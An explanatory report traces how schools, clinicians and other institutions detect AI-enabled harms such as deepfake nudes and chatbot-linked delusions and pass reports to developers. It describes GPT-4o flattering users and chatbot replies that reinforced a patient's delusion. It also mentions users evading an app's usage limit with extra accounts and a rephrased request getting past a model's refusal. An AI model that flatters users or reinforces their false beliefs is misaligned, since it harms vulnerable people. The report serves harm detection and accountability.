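# How schools, clinics, police and platforms detect AI-enabled harms and report them to developers

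## The steps between a harm and a fix

AI harm reporting passes information about an injury, a crime or some other loss from the people who first see it to the people who can change the AI system behind it. Those who see it first often work in a school, a clinic, a police force, a child-protection hotline or an online platform. These are downstream institutions, which see the effects of AI use but build no models themselves. A developer is the organisation that trained a model and can change it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer offers or uses a product that runs on a model, often one it did not train. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and runs ChatGPT on it.

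In an invented case, a pupil faints in a lesson. The next day she tells the school counsellor that she had not eaten for three days and that the chatbot in a homework app had advised the fast. A small company sells the app and pays a large developer to use its model. Six things have to happen before the developer can do anything about that advice.

1. Someone notices the harm. This takes contact with the pupil and enough familiarity with her to see that something is wrong. Her parents, her teachers and the counsellor have both; the two companies have neither.
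2. Someone recognises that AI played a part. A faint looks the same whatever caused it, so the counsellor has to ask where the idea of the fast came from. At this point only the pupil knows.
3. Someone identifies the product and the model. The pupil can name the app. The app company knows which model it was running that evening, and perhaps which version. Steps 2 and 3 together make up attribution.
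4. Someone reports it. The counsellor needs an address, the right to share a child's information, and some record of the conversation, which may exist only on the pupil's phone.
5. The developer triages the report, which means judging its urgency and sending it to a team that can act. The school knows how badly the advice hurt the pupil. The companies hold the record of how the advice came about.
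6. The developer changes something and tells the reporter. It needs to have found the cause, and it needs a name to write back to, which an anonymous report does not supply.

The third step requires more detail than a layperson would guess. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting form, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list what developers need before they can fix a problem: the model, its version, the location (because laws differ) and the channel through which the user reached it. Their example is Claude, Anthropic's model, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People reach it through Anthropic's website, an API (an interface that lets other software call the model) or another company's product. Most of the twelve reporting systems they surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

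### What the school sees and what the developer sees

The counsellor sees the pupil but has no access to the logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a full log as containing the user's messages, the standing instructions the model received, any outside material it read, its intermediate reasoning, its answers and the time of each. Developers and deployers can keep all this, but they cannot see what happens in the classroom. The log of that evening might end with the pupil typing "thanks", but it would not show that she collapsed two days later.

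A conversation ID can link a report of harm to the developer's log of the conversation, and OpenAI lets users attach one to a complaint. But developers may keep logs only for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If the homework company has such an agreement, or if the counsellor's report takes six weeks to arrive, the developer may have no log to check.

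The developer also can't simply give the counsellor its logs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites earlier work on the legal obstacles: logs can contain personal data that a company may not share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing.

A developer can have the logs and still struggle to find the cause. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with logs and training records, the cause was not obvious to OpenAI's staff, who concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. Other faults are easier to trace. In May 2025 someone altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and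 Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated chats. Fixing a fault like that takes an edit to a few lines of text, with no retraining. If the homework company had written a system prompt telling the model never to refuse a pupil's question, that company would need to make the fix, and a report sent only to the developer would have gone to the wrong organisation.

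### From model to product to user

The homework app is part of a short AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain as a network of organisations in which those upstream provide something that those downstream need. Chip makers supply cloud companies, which supply model developers, which supply the firms that build applications for users. The paper's data cover about 9,700 organisations named in more than 13,000 public documents, but not private deals. A counsellor trying to look up which model a small homework app uses could easily find nothing.

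Each organisation between a harm and its fix controls only part of the system, and none necessarily sees the whole. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot: one company provides the model, another hosts it, a third adds safety filters and specialist knowledge, and the user's own messages shape it further. Information can fail to travel up or down this chain. A developer does not know how people use its model unless a deployer or customer monitors that use and passes the information on, according to the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of what developers disclose, which Rao and colleagues quote. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may not know of a risk: suppliers may keep quiet for commercial reasons, they may be unaware that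 they created the risk, or the risk may arise from the combination of parts and appear only in use. For example, a model that answers adults sensibly about fasting and an app that never tells the model its users are children can each look harmless to the people who made them.

All this assumes that the developer runs the model on computers it controls, or at least that someone in the chain keeps records and responds to inquiries. That assumption fails for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's output. Anyone can then download the model and run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this makes use harder to monitor, and release is irreversible because a hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down but can't remove copies on other machines. In *How Far Behind the Frontier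 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that people can run such a model privately with no data returning to its provider, and that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access.

Where the counsellor might find a record depends on who runs the model. If the homework company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the company may have logs, but the developer has none. If an older brother runs the model on a laptop, the only record is on that laptop. The sixth step changes too, because the host of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

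### Incidents, hazards, flaws and vulnerabilities

The terms flaw, hazard, incident and vulnerability recur in this field, and people use them loosely. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone or something to violate a safety, security or similar policy. In the pupil's case, the flaw is that the model will recommend a three-day fast to a child. That flaw existed before she opened the app, and it would have existed even if she had ignored the advice. A hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to harm, such as the same flaw in an app for schoolchildren when nobody checks what it tells them about food. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has actually occurred. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If the developer had trained the model to refuse questions about fasting, and a classmate found a phrasing that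 gets round the refusal, that weakness would be a vulnerability.

The distinction between a hazard and a vulnerability comes as much from professional habit as from logic. Longpre and colleagues define the two terms identically and note that safety engineers say "hazard" while security professionals say "vulnerability." This matters in practice because the two professions built separate reporting channels. A participant in one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?", and a school counsellor is unlikely to know which channel to use either.

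Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. If the pupil had shown the counsellor the advice before acting on it, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would still call this an incident, because they include events that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD would call it a hazard, because it reserves "incident" for events that led to harm. Laws define "serious" incidents more narrowly. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI follows the same pattern, which nobody has established, a system that accepts only reports of actual harm would miss most of the warnings.

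### Misuse by a person, harmful behaviour by a model

The pupil who fainted meant no harm, and no malice prompted the homework app's bad advice. If a boy in her class used an image generator to make a fake nude from her photograph and passed it round, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would class his act as malicious use, the deliberate use of a system to cause harm. It reserves "malfunction" for cases where a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended.

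A school will probably notice the fake picture sooner than the fast, because there is a complaint, an image and a suspect. Its procedures for bullying and sexual harassment also apply. But those procedures are meant to establish who did it, and staff can complete them without recording which tool the boy used, so the case may well go no further than the third step. The fast is harder to catch because it has no culprit, its signs resemble those of an ordinary diet or a bad week, and the conversation was private. That case is more likely to be lost at the second step.

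A developer can usually respond to misuse by suspending an account, while bad advice calls for a change to the model or its instructions. Many cases involve both misuse and a flaw in the model. For example, a generator that makes a sexual image of a child on request has a flaw, whatever the user intended. The FLARE-AI form therefore opens with separate questions about whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. It also asks whether the case involves child sexual abuse material (CSAM), real or synthetic. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept a submission, because possessing or forwarding such an image can be a crime, even as evidence.

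### Three routes for a report

The counsellor can write directly to the developer, but she is more likely to write to the homework company. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on faulty products in general, in which consumers took their problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. For an AI product, the firm closest to the user is the deployer, and the developer learns of a case reported there only if the deployer forwards it.

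She can also go through an intermediary, such as a regulator, a hotline, an incident database or a security coordinator like the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software makers handle security weaknesses. With a good intermediary, the reporter doesn't need to know whom to tell. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, one of Wei and Heim's examples from other industries, is a single contact point for reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each report to the right agency. AI has little like this. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI reports don't share them with other groups by default, so a person who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to notify each one. Databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on news articles, and Ezell and colleagues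 observe that they contain no logs.

The remaining route is public pressure, through the press or a lawsuit. One example involves Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. The American consumer group PIRG tested the bear and found that it explained how to find and light matches and would discuss sex at length. FoloToy suspended sales. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in the monitor dated 15 November, identifies the bear's model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 20 November, OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that it had suspended "this developer" earlier that week for violating its policies. OpenAI was referring to FoloToy, which this report calls a deployer because it built its product on OpenAI's model. Futurism's *Bear Market*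 quotes the policy, which forbids using OpenAI's services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18.

PIRG found a flaw in testing, and the accounts name no injured child, so there is no date of first harm. It was the first institution to notice, by mid-November 2025 at the latest, and the accounts mention no notice to OpenAI before PIRG's report. OpenAI's first known change was the suspension, within about a week of the OECD entry. That was fast, but it cut off only one customer, and none of the coverage mentions a change to the model. FoloToy soon resumed selling the bear on its website at the same $99 price. According to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A parent who then complained to OpenAI about a newly bought Kumma would have contacted the wrong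 company.

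## How schools notice AI misuse and whom they tell

A school finds out about AI misuse when someone tells a member of staff, as the pupil who fainted told her counsellor, or when software that monitors school accounts flags something a pupil has typed. The best-documented school cases concern sexualised fake images of pupils, often called deepfake nudes, and came to light because someone reported them.

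### When a pupil tells an adult

Estimates of how many pupils are affected by deepfake nudes differ widely, partly because researchers ask different questions. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth*, and 1 in 17 of the teenagers reported being victims. *Hand in Hand*, a report by Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), asked whether people had heard of a deepfake nude of someone connected with their school during the 2024–25 year. It found that 12% of students, 10% of parents and 8% of teachers had. According to K-12 Dive, CDT surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents between June and August 2025. The lower figure for teachers is consistent with pupils hearing first, but the teacher sample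 also covered grades 6 to 8, so the two groups don't match exactly.

Common Sense Media's *Teens and Explicit Deepfakes in the Age of AI* is based on a nationally representative survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 44% had seen fake nudes or other sexualised AI imagery, and that nearly one in five had made some or knew someone who had. In a 2026 PLOS One study led by Chad Steel of George Mason University, 55.3% of 557 teenagers had created at least one "nudified" image, The Jerusalem Post reports. The two results are hard to reconcile, because the first figure also includes teenagers who only knew someone who had made such images, and so should be the higher of the two. Either one sample is unlike American teenagers in general or the two studies counted different things. A school would be unwise to plan around the 55.3% figure until another study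 replicates it.

It is harder to establish how many victims tell their school. Only 20% of the teenagers in the Common Sense survey had discussed the issue with a trusted adult, but that figure isn't limited to victims. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a survey of 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17, covers all kinds of online sexual interactions, including requests for nude photos. Of those who had experienced one, 87% used an online tool, such as blocking or reporting, 46% sought help offline, and one in five told nobody. Thorn counts caregivers, friends and trusted adults together as offline help, so the share who went to a teacher is unknown. In the same group, 15% asked an AI tool for advice, so a chatbot company may have a record of harm that no adult at the school has heard about.

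A pupil who speaks up may tell a teacher who has no procedure to follow. In the CDT survey, 21% of teachers said their school or district had shared a procedure for deepfake nudes, 69% said it had not, and the rest were unsure. Only 10% had learned in training whom to tell inside the school or district, and 11% of students said their school had told them whom to approach. Not much had changed a year later, when new survey data in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) showed that many educators knew little about the risk.

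Preparation for chatbot harms is no better. Of the teachers CDT surveyed, 11% had received training on what to do if a pupil's AI use seemed to be damaging their well-being. Yet 42% of students said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support during the year. The counsellor in the invented case would probably have had to work out for herself that she should ask about the homework app.

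### A day at a Louisiana middle school

At about 7 a.m. on 26 August 2025, three girls went to the guidance counsellor at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana. Boys at the school had been talking about AI-made nude images of girls there, and the three girls accused a classmate and two students from other schools of spreading the images on Snapchat and possibly TikTok. They had not seen the images themselves. In *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, an Associated Press report, Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reconstructed what happened next.

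The girls also asked the sheriff's deputy assigned to the school for help. He searched social media and found nothing, which is unsurprising because Snapchat deletes messages seconds after someone views them. The principal said no student took responsibility. One of the girls, aged 13, went back to the counsellor in the afternoon and asked to call her father. She said staff refused. She texted her sister, "It's not getting handled." At 2 p.m. the principal checked again and, to her knowledge, there were no pictures. Fifteen minutes later the girl boarded the school bus and found a boy showing the images to a friend. She hit him, and the district expelled her.

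Staff had doubted the girls because no picture was found. When messages disappear, a missing picture is weak evidence that none existed, and the girl's lawyer later asked why the deputy had not checked the accused boy's phone. The district disputes that it failed to act. It says administrators and the school's officer began investigating immediately, CBS News reports, and the superintendent said staff had followed every protocol for reporting misconduct. Staff could have followed every protocol and still failed to act, since the protocols were old. The school's cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018, and its guidance on AI dealt mainly with academic work.

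Detectives opened an investigation with the school the same day, according to WBRZ's *Middle school student charged for allegedly sharing explicit photos of other students* (2025). Investigators eventually found AI-made nudes of eight students and two adults. The sheriff's department charged one boy three weeks after the fight and a second in December, each with ten counts under a new state law on spreading AI-made images.

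The first known harm therefore occurred on or before 26 August 2025, and the school received its first notice that morning. The other two dates are missing, as Hollingsworth and Brook name no app and mention no notice to an app maker or model developer, or any change by either. Within a day the information had passed from pupils to a counsellor, a deputy and detectives, who were all trying to find out who had made and shared the pictures.

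### What monitoring software can see

School monitoring software, such as Gaggle, Lightspeed Alert and GoGuardian, tracks what pupils do online, which can include their searches, emails and screen contents. In the CDT survey, 89% of teachers said their school used such software, but only half of parents knew that their child's school did.

Gaggle's software scans the text and files pupils create on school accounts or devices and flags possible signs of self-harm, violence or sexual content. A human reviewer then checks what it flags. Gaggle says it has analysed 28 billion items and flagged 162 million for review, or about six in every thousand, according to News From The States. Alerts that pass review go to school officials, who decide whether to speak to the pupil, call the parents or do nothing. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that some systems can also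 notify the police immediately.

Some of these products read text that a pupil types but never sends. At a Florida school trialling Lightspeed Alert, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Staff took them away about five minutes later, according to a pupil who interviewed the teacher for the school newspaper. Such software could also capture a prompt typed into a chatbot, and a product that records screens could capture the answer. The school would then have the exact wording, the time and the name of the website, which would help with attribution, but it would still not know which version of the model had replied.

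Few figures on false alerts exist, because the companies keep them private and most schools don't track them. Lurye's analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, is the exception. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Staff called students from one photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity in photographs that Gaggle had already deleted from the students' Google Drives. The students cleared themselves with copies on their own devices. If the pictures had been deepfakes, the deletion might have left an investigator without the original file. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that Lawrence has since replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, which monitors the same kinds of material.

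A false or trivial alert can harm a pupil. In August 2023 Gaggle's software flagged an offensive joke that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee had made in a chat linked to her school email. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother says she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended, which was to spot early warning signs before a matter reached the police. Other alerts may have saved lives. Officials in Lawrence say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health assessment. Neither figure measures how many pupils in danger the software missed.

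Monitoring software covers much less outside school equipment. Of the 716 teachers surveyed by CDT whose schools monitored pupils, 90% said the monitoring covered school-issued devices and 29% said it covered personal ones. Half said it ran only during school hours, and 39% said it continued outside them. Some products follow the account, so they may still monitor a pupil who logs in to a school account on a family computer. The software usually can't detect what a pupil does with a private chatbot account on their own phone, or a picture that boys share on Snapchat. Published accounts of the Thibodaux case don't mention a software alert.

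The bans on pupils' use of AI that New York City and Los Angeles announced in autumn 2026 could leave schools seeing even less of that use. A district can block a chatbot on its own laptops and accounts, but not on a pupil's phone at home. If pupils keep using AI there, the school loses the prompts that its software might have flagged. A ban may also discourage disclosure. Thorn warns that children who get into trouble on platforms they were too young to use may hide it because they fear punishment or blame, and a pupil who has broken a school rule by consulting a chatbot has a similar reason to keep quiet. On the other hand, a ban would make any AI use on a school device stand out, and an attempt to open a blocked chatbot could lead to a useful conversation. It is too early to know which effect is larger.

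### From a fake nude to the model behind it

A "nudify" app takes a photograph of a clothed person and returns a fake nude. Tracing one of these images to its source means going through several organisations. The image may have reached the school through Snapchat or Discord, which did not generate it but can identify the account that posted it. The person who made it used an app or website, and the only record of which one may be on that person's phone or in an email receipt. The app's operator knows which image model it runs. The model's developer might have logs of the requests if the model is closed, but not if it is open-weight.

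Schools rarely get past the first of these steps. The picture may carry no mark of the app, and a screenshot can strip out any data stored in the original file. Staff can ask the pupil who made it, but he may deny everything, and only police can compel a platform to hand over records or use a warrant to seize a phone.

A case at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, shows how long the answer can take even with police involved. In November 2023 a boy there sent an AI-made nude of a girl to a chat room of fellow students, apparently by mistake. Someone then sent an anonymous tip through Safe2Say Something, a state attorney general's office service that vets tips and forwards them to schools, police or both, according to The Star's *Student in US who experienced 'deepest violation' from AI nudes speaks out* (2024). The tip named a student and mentioned Discord, according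 to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office. The school did not call the police. Its head later told police that the boy had denied the accusation, Fortune (2024) reported.

Two boys kept making images until May 2024, about six months after the tip. That month the school received more information, and on 4 June it reported the matter to ChildLine, Pennsylvania's child-abuse hotline. The criminal investigation began only because parents went to the police. Detectives found 347 images and videos in Discord's records and identified 60 victims, 59 of them minors. In March 2026 a judge sentenced each boy to six months' probation and $12,000 in restitution, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates* (2026).

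According to the district attorney's account, one of the boys said the app imposed a "cooling off" period before it would alter more pictures, so the two of them created several email addresses to keep going. The app's operator could have seen a run of new accounts uploading photographs of the same girls, a sign of misuse that nobody at the school could have seen. The district attorney calls the product only "an artificial intelligence application". Investigators had the phone, the Discord records and the boy's own description, so they may well know the app's name, but they have not published it.

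The victims' families apparently don't know it either. Thirteen girls and their parents sued the school and ten unidentified AI companies in June 2026. In an amended complaint filed on 23 November 2026, they still listed the companies as "John Doe AI Companies 1-10" and said they expected to learn the names through discovery, the stage at which a court can compel the other side to produce evidence. In the complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises, the families allege that the companies lacked adequate age checks and moderation, and they ask the court to order safeguards against making CSAM. The school has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it met its legal duties, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026).

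In Lancaster, the first known harm and the school's first notice both date from November 2023. Three years later, there is no public record that anyone notified a developer or that a developer changed anything. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1623* (2026), dates only from August 2026 and identifies the developers by categories such as makers of "synthetic image generation technology", so a company that searched the database for its own name would not find the case.

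Three high school students in Tennessee have taken their complaint to an AI developer through a lawsuit. In December 2025 an anonymous message alerted one of them that someone was distributing sexual images of her online, some based on her homecoming and yearbook photographs. Police arrested a suspect later that month and took his phone. In March 2026 the students sued xAI, alleging that he had used an app that either licensed xAI's technology or bought access to its chatbot, Grok. They call the app a "cut-out or middleman" (Loller, 2026, *Three Tennessee teenagers are suing Elon Musk's xAI*). xAI did not respond to a request for comment, and nobody has proved the alleged link to its technology.

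If the students are right, their lawsuit identified a developer in about three months, which the Lancaster families have not managed in three years. The harm and the first police involvement date from December 2025 or earlier, and the lawsuit is the first known notice to xAI about these particular girls. Loller mentions no later change to the model. The students also allege that no method yet exists for allowing sexual images of adults while completely blocking those of children. If so, xAI could fully act on a report about images of children only by stopping the model from producing any sexual images, which is a business decision as much as a technical one.

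### Discipline, police and child protection

Once a school has identified a culprit, punishment tends to follow quickly. In the CDT survey, 37 teachers knew of a deepfake nude that a student at their school had shared and could report the consequences. Of these teachers, 59% described a severe consequence, meaning a long suspension, expulsion or a report to police, and 24% described a police report specifically. Counselling was the most common single response, at 39%. These percentages are rough because the sample is so small. Experts cited by Education Week (2026) say that efforts to punish perpetrators have outweighed prevention and help for victims.

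Privacy rules limit what schools can say. The Louisiana district cited federal student privacy law when it declined to discuss the accused boy's discipline. A developer that asked a school about a named pupil would probably get a similar answer, though naming the app would not necessarily identify anyone.

Schools may have no legal duty to report AI misuse to child-protection services. The Lancaster district attorney found that staff did not have to tell ChildLine, because Pennsylvania's definition of child abuse exempted harm by one child to another, with exceptions that did not include AI-made sexual images. A bill that would require staff to report such images passed the state Senate in November 2025 and was pending in the House in March 2026. It would get cases to child-protection workers sooner, but the Inquirer's account of the bill does not suggest that those workers would have to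 tell an app maker.

Reports about the images themselves go elsewhere. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires social media companies to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a verified request, and the CyberTipline takes reports of child sexual exploitation. In Australia, pupils, parents and schools can complain about such images, including AI-made ones, to a single national regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which can order their removal. A removal request needs the picture's address but not the name of the app that made it. A regulator that handles complaints from many schools could notice the same app coming up repeatedly, which no single school can do. But it would have to ask each complainant what made the picture, and pass the answer on, before any developer could act on the pattern.

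Lawmakers in the San Francisco Bay Area want to crack down on the sites and apps that make sexual AI images, according to KQED's *Nearly Half of Teens Report Seeing AI Sexual Content*. Closing a site or app would stop pupils from using it without the school having to trace the model behind it. But the operator could reopen under another name or switch models, as FoloToy did with its bear, and the next school to find an image would again have to start with a pupil and his phone.

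## How clinicians notice chatbot harms and where they can report them

Doctors and therapists usually see AI harms as symptoms. A fake nude leaves a picture that someone may find, but a patient who has hardly slept for a week and believes something impossible could be ill for many reasons, and no blood test can show whether a chatbot was involved. The best-documented harm of this kind is delusion, a false belief that a person holds firmly despite the evidence. Journalists and some researchers call these cases "AI psychosis" (psychosis is a loss of contact with reality). Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that the label is provisional and does not correspond to any diagnosis.

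### From a hypothesis to a case report

In August 2023, nine months after the launch of ChatGPT, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist and professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots could be dangerous for people prone to delusions. He had experimented with chatbots himself and was relying on what he calls a gut feeling. Chatbot users and especially their relatives then began writing to him, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Their messages supported his suspicion, but he could not examine the people who wrote or change a model.

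Between May and August 2025, Rolling Stone, The New York Times, Futurism and The Wall Street Journal published accounts of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots heavily. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analysed 71 later articles on 36 cases, dating from September 2025 to January 2026. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to grade the harm, 35 concerned a suicide, and some of those deaths have led to lawsuits. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and police or medical documents in only one. Journalists could often read the conversation but seldom had the person's medical history, so they may have missed drug use, lack of sleep or an earlier illness.

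Østergaard asked clinicians to fill that gap by describing cases themselves, with their patients' consent. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first such reports, came from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) but no history of psychosis, and who took a prescribed stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

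ChatGPT's replies included a warning that it could never replace her brother. But over another sleepless night it also produced a list of his "digital footprints" and described emerging tools for "digital resurrection". One reply read, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. She went home after seven days, once antipsychotic medication had cleared the delusions. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after she lost more sleep because of a flight, the delusions returned and she spent another three days in hospital.

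Pierre and colleagues give no calendar dates, but by Ms A's second admission ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It is therefore probable that the first harm occurred and the hospital first noticed it between May and August of that year. The case report does not mention anyone notifying OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-5 to recognise signs of distress better, but nothing connects that change to Ms A.

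### What the health records show

In early 2026 Østergaard's group published a search of psychiatric records in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*. The records covered all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025. The researchers searched these patients' 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings that ChatGPT suggested, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted a case if chatbot use had potentially contributed to symptoms, for example by reinforcing a delusion or encouraging an obsession with calories, or if the patient had asked a chatbot about suicide methods.

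Thirty-eight patients met that test. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness.

The count depends heavily on what staff wrote, because nobody questioned the patients systematically. A case could appear only if a chatbot came up in conversation and the clinician recorded it using one of the 22 search terms. A note that mentioned only "AI" or "Gemini" would not have matched. The number of matching notes rose over time, but in Aarhus University's *New research* Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He also expects that far more cases went undetected. The notes cannot show what would have happened to these 38 people without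 a chatbot.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues describe a larger search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. They searched notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 on 215,712 patients in mental health care for AI-related keywords, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in unremarkable ways, such as looking up recipes.

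The Danish group counted every kind of psychiatric harm and found 38 patients, or 0.07% of the total, which is five times the Vanderbilt rate. Its 11 patients with delusions make up 0.02%, which is close to the Vanderbilt figure. Both numbers are a better measure of what clinicians record than of how many patients chatbots harm.

Bergson and colleagues also sorted their 28 patients by the chatbot's role. It amplified existing symptoms in 18, became the object of the delusion in six, and brought on symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. Yet 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. Both results can be true if many of these patients were already becoming ill when they turned to a chatbot, and 24 of the 28 had received outpatient treatment before.

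Twenty-four of the 28 interactions were documented in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this coincides with the model's documented tendency to flatter users, but acknowledge that their design cannot establish a cause. The timing is weak evidence because more than half of the study period came after the release, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were growing. Clinical evidence also arrives late. The Vanderbilt paper appeared more than a year after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model.

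More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told The New York Times about their experiences with patients' chatbot use for an article published on 26 January 2026, and most of what they described was negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). A Vanderbilt psychologist had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges and found that chatbot use had intensified delusions before the crime in two of those cases. Some clinicians also mentioned benefits, such as practising skills between sessions.

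These accounts cannot simply be added to the other figures. The psychologist's seven patients may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study. Ms A is almost certainly another of the newspaper's examples, a healthcare professional on ADHD medication who became convinced after two nights that her dead brother was communicating through digital footprints.

### The dispute over cause

A chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an illness that had already begun, or merely supply the theme of an illness that would have developed anyway, as radio and television did for earlier patients. Ms A's case offers some support for each view. She had never been psychotic before, and in her chat logs the delusion grows with the chatbot's encouragement. But she was also short of sleep, took a stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Her second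 episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which by then she found "much harder to manipulate".

Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped the first delusion to form. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science for *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. In a letter replying to the case report, *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Jutla attributes the problem less to individual products than to the broader idea of "AI" that companies use to present them. If that is right, fixing one version of one model will not help much. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but he says his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it.

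Olisaeloka and colleagues point out that illness could also lead to heavy chatbot use, since a person who is becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night. Dated transcripts could help show which came first, and UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a joint study of chat logs with Stanford. Researchers at South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, plan to search anonymised records for chatbot use and to review a set of records from people with psychosis.

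Developers can act on some of these reports before knowing whether the chatbot made anyone ill. For example, a model that urges a patient to refuse prescribed medicine has a flaw even if the patient ignored it.

### Asking the patient and finding the transcript

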